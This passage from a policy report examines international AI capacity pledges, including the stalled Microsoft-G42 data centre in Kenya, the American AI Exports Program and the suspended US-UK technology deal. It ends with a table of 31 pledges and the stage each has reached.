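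Ruto's figure implies a data centre of about 1,000 megawatts, which is hard to reconcile with the $1 billion budget. By a common rule of thumb, the building and its power equipment cost about $10 million a megawatt, excluding chips. At that price, the budget would pay for around 100 megawatts, or 3% of Kenya's capacity. Ruto was probably describing a much larger build-out that might have come later. He also had reason to stress the shortage, because he was defending a plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other large projects.

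Microsoft and G42 wanted Kenya to guarantee that its public bodies would buy a set amount of computing capacity every year, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Talks broke down after Kenya didn't commit to the amount they requested. Semafor also reports that Kenya's technology ministry had sought funding for the project in 2025 and that the National Treasury had not approved it.

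A guarantee of this kind, known as an offtake agreement, moves the risk of an empty data centre from the owner to the buyer. Suppose a centre needs $200 million a year in revenue, private customers are likely to provide half, and the government guarantees the other $100 million. If ministries use only $30 million worth of computing a year, the treasury pays the remaining $70 million for machines that nobody uses.

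Both sides had reasonable positions. Kenya's private market is probably too small to fill a $1 billion data centre, and Kenya would have had to find the money while it was arguing with the International Monetary Fund over its budget. A guarantee that started at $10 million and rose by $10 million a year as ministries moved their systems over might have suited both sides better. It would have committed Kenya to $550 million over ten years instead of $1 billion. The companies would have had to build in stages to match, which would also have eased the electricity problem.

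The ministry insisted that the project "is not failed or withdrawn". John Tanui, its principal secretary, said that talks were continuing and that the scale "still requires some structuring", according to Capacity, a trade publication. Microsoft hasn't formally cancelled the project either. The head of G42 International talked about the group's African work at the Abu Dhabi forum in November, and The National's account of the speech doesn't mention Kenya, which is a weak hint of the project's prospects.

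The project was held up, then, over what Kenya would give in return. The announcement settled what Kenya would provide on the ground but not how much computing it would buy, which was by far the more expensive obligation. If the parties had negotiated the purchase before the state visit, they might have announced a smaller data centre or none at all.

### How the American offer changed

In September 2024 the Biden administration launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with eight technology companies. Together they promised more than $100 million to give developing countries better access to AI models and computing, train people and build local data sets. The administration left office four months later, and it isn't clear how much of the money reached those countries.

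President Trump replaced this approach with one based on sales. His order of 23 July 2025 called for an American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department launched that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Under the programme, groups of American companies put together "full-stack" packages of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for a particular sector, and the government picks which ones to promote. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a chosen package may get help from American diplomats, priority in export licensing and referrals for federal finance.

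Companies had submitted 78 applications when the first call closed at the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The agency then had to review them. The US Department of Commerce calls the chosen packages a "menu" that American officials will offer to foreign buyers.

A complete package could help a country that lacks several parts of AI capacity, since one missing part can stop a whole project. But the companies design these packages before they know the buyer, so a ministry may get a model that works badly in its language. A buyer that takes every layer from one group of suppliers will also find it harder to replace any of them. Commerce plans a second type of consortium, which companies would form for a specific deal and which would cover only the layers that deal needs. This type is closer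 to matching because it starts from what a buyer wants.

Washington used Technology Prosperity Deals with closer partners. Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed one in September 2025 covering AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) presented it as a way of exporting America's "world-class tech stack". Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. A working group led by ministers was to meet by April 2026, and the two governments would review progress every year, according to *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal*, a summary by the CBI, the British employers' federation.

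The United States suspended the deal within three months. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported that, according to the British side, Washington had pressed for trade concessions outside the technology partnership. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on 16 December 2025 that work would resume once Britain made "substantial progress" in trade talks. American complaints included British rules on food and industrial goods.

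Work restarted in February 2026, but mainly on nuclear energy, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The AI and quantum parts were not progressing, according to *СМИ* (2026), a summary of the same *Financial Times* report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. In October Kirkwood still called the revival "partial". Companies had abandoned investment pledges linked to the deal, and the two governments still disagreed over online safety rules and Britain's 2% tax on the revenue of large digital companies.

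Linking technology to trade can hold together a small agreement that would fail alone, because a country that values its whole relationship with a partner has more to lose by breaking any one promise. But it also means a quarrel about beef can stop work on AI, even when both sides have kept their technology commitments. The British deal was not legally binding, so Britain had no claim against the United States when this happened.

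The United States went on to sign similar deals with Japan and South Korea in October 2025 and with Sweden in 2026. Munga sees these deals as reciprocal and adaptable to each partner, and proposes one for Kenya. Munga argues that the United States has no structured AI partnership in Africa, while China has become the dominant supplier of the continent's digital infrastructure. In 2024 China promised African countries a $50 billion package that included a digital technology centre and 20 digital infrastructure projects.

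The British case is a warning for Kenya, which has far less bargaining power and would find a suspension harder to resist. If Kenya signs, it should ask for several months' notice of any suspension and a clause that keeps training and joint testing going during trade disputes. It should also settle any purchase guarantees before the signing ceremony, because it has already seen one billion-dollar project stall over them.

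### Where the pledges stand

The table covers pledges to share AI capacity across borders and leaves out purely commercial sales. "At least" marks a pledge whose later history is uncertain.

| Pledge | Kind | Sum or quantity | What the other side owes | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British testing agreements with the United States and Canada, 2024 | Evaluation | At least one joint test with the United States | Shared testing | Delivered with the United States; at least signed with Canada |
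| Joint agent test with Kenya, 2025 | Evaluation | 156 tasks in Kiswahili on two models | Translation, labelling, ten new tasks | Delivered |
| Singapore's red-teaming exercises, 2024 and 2026 | Evaluation | 54 experts and 308 online testers, then more than 80 people | Local institutes nominate testers | Delivered |
| Germany's FAIR Forward, 2019–26 | Mostly training | 254,127 online learners; 180 bootcamp seats | Staff time | Delivered; lasting skills mostly unmeasured |
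| Italy's AI Hub, 2026 | Compute | 1.5 million GPU hours for 130 ventures | Nothing specific | Partly delivered; hours used unpublished |
| US–UAE partnership, 2025 | Compute | Up to 500,000 chips a year | Data centres in the United States; security rules | Partly delivered |
| EuroHPC Antennas, 2025 | Compute | About €55 million for 13 countries | Matching national money | Funded; GPU hours unpublished |
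| British and Canadian AI for Development programme | Research and training | Varies by project | Varies by institution | At least funded |
| UAE's AI for Development Initiative, 2025 | Loans | $1 billion | Governments repay loans for Emirati products | About a tenth funded, by ADEX's account |
| Condor Galaxy India, 2026 | Compute | 64 systems | Indian institute helps to run it | Signed as a term sheet |
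| India–UAE data centre, 2024 | Compute | 2 gigawatts | None published | Signed; missing from later lists |
| Italy, India and Kenya, 2026 | Applications | 15 uses of AI | Each names a body to take part | Signed |
| UNDP and GSMA, 2026 | Compute and skills | None published | Operators' networks, with no known condition | Signed |
| Global network of AI capacity centres, 2026 | Several | 27 centres | Members share what they choose | Signed |
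| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Cooperation | 29 countries; no sum | None announced | Signed |
| Japan's training in Africa, 2025 | Training | 30,000 people; 500 core professionals | None set for universities | Signed between the Matsuo Lab and UNDP |
| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, 2025 | General | £31 billion from companies | Aligned policy and shared standards | Signed, suspended, partly resumed; some investments withdrawn |
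| US deals with Japan, South Korea and Sweden, 2025–26 | General | Varies | Varies | At least signed |
| Africa AI Fund, 2025 | Finance | $60 billion | No named contributor | Announced |
| Kenyan data centre, 2024 | Compute | $1 billion | Land, power terms and purchases that Kenya didn't guarantee | Announced; stalled by May 2026 |
| China's training places, 2026 | Training | 5,000 over five years | None reported | Announced |
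| China's digital projects in Africa, 2024 | Infrastructure | 20 projects and a centre | Uncertain | At least announced |
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | Several | More than $100 million | Uncertain | At least announced |
| American AI Exports Program, 2025 | Sales | 78 applications | Buyers pay | Announced; applications under review in July 2026 |
| British AI fund for the Global South, 2026 | Finance | €58 million | Uncertain | At least announced |
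| Italy's fund for African start-ups, 2026 | Finance | €50 million | None reported | At least announced |
| UNDP compute accelerator, 2025 | Compute | 120 places | Uncertain | At least announced |
| New Delhi Declaration and charter, 2026 | General | None | None | Announced |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network, 2025 | Evaluation | None published by July 2026 | Malaysia hosts the secretariat | At least announced |
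| Japan–ASEAN partnership, 2026 | Evaluation | None reported | None reported | Announced |
| Global Fund for AI, 2025 | Finance | $1 billion to $3 billion | Agreed results | Proposed, not yet pledged |

Six of the 31 pledges have delivered at least something. Three of these are testing exercises, which cost little and which a few institutes can run without waiting for a parliament or power company to act. Only the exchange between Washington and Abu Dhabi is very large, and it also requires the most from the receiving country.

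### Why some stages are missing

Some stages are unclear because one party has the figure but hasn't published it, as with Cineca's usage logs and ADEX's list of borrowers. In other cases, such as the UNDP and GSMA partnership, the parties never set a countable amount. In a few, the parties' accounts differ, as G42's and the Indian government's do over Condor Galaxy India.

Programmes that have results to show are more likely to publish them, so a missing report is some evidence of weak delivery. Suppose, with invented rates, that half of all pledges deliver, and that 60% of those publish their figures, compared with 10% of those that fail. A missing report would then lower the chance that a pledge delivered from 50% to about 31%, which is reason to ask questions but far from proof of failure.

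Okolo found the same weakness in earlier AI declarations, which gave little information about what happened to the money that came with them. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies lists among its publications an overview of financing announcements for AI capacity from 2020 to 2025. Adding columns for the sums that donors had signed, paid and delivered would show where each pledge had stopped.

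### Whether it is too soon to judge

Most of these pledges are less than two years old, and older compacts, such as MCC's grants and South Africa's energy partnership, were also slow to start. By their standard, a low rate of delivery in December 2026 is normal for a data centre, and the Kenyan project may still go ahead.

This defence works less well for other kinds of support. Start-ups were using Italy's GPU hours within four months of the announcement, and the first chips for the UAE arrived within a year. Compute on an existing machine, short courses and joint tests don't need five years of preparation, and a fund doesn't need that long to find its first donors. Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, called for a global health fund in April 2001. The Global Fund opened in January 2002 and approved its first grants that April. It had advantages that the Africa AI Fund lacks, including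 the urgency of an epidemic that was killing millions of people and strong support from rich governments. Still, the African fund has not named a contributor in 20 months.

Countries that wait for AI support also risk the offer ending before they are ready to use it, which was mostly not a problem under the older compacts. The American approach changed completely between September 2024 and July 2025, so a country that had spent a year preparing a request for the first programme would have found it replaced by a sales programme.

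It seems fairest to judge each pledge by its own timetable. Kenya's data centre missed its date. Japan has until August 2028 to train its 30,000 people, and China has until 2031 to fill its 5,000 places, so neither is late. The Kigali declaration sets no date for its $60 billion, so the signatories can keep saying it is too soon to judge that pledge until they choose one.
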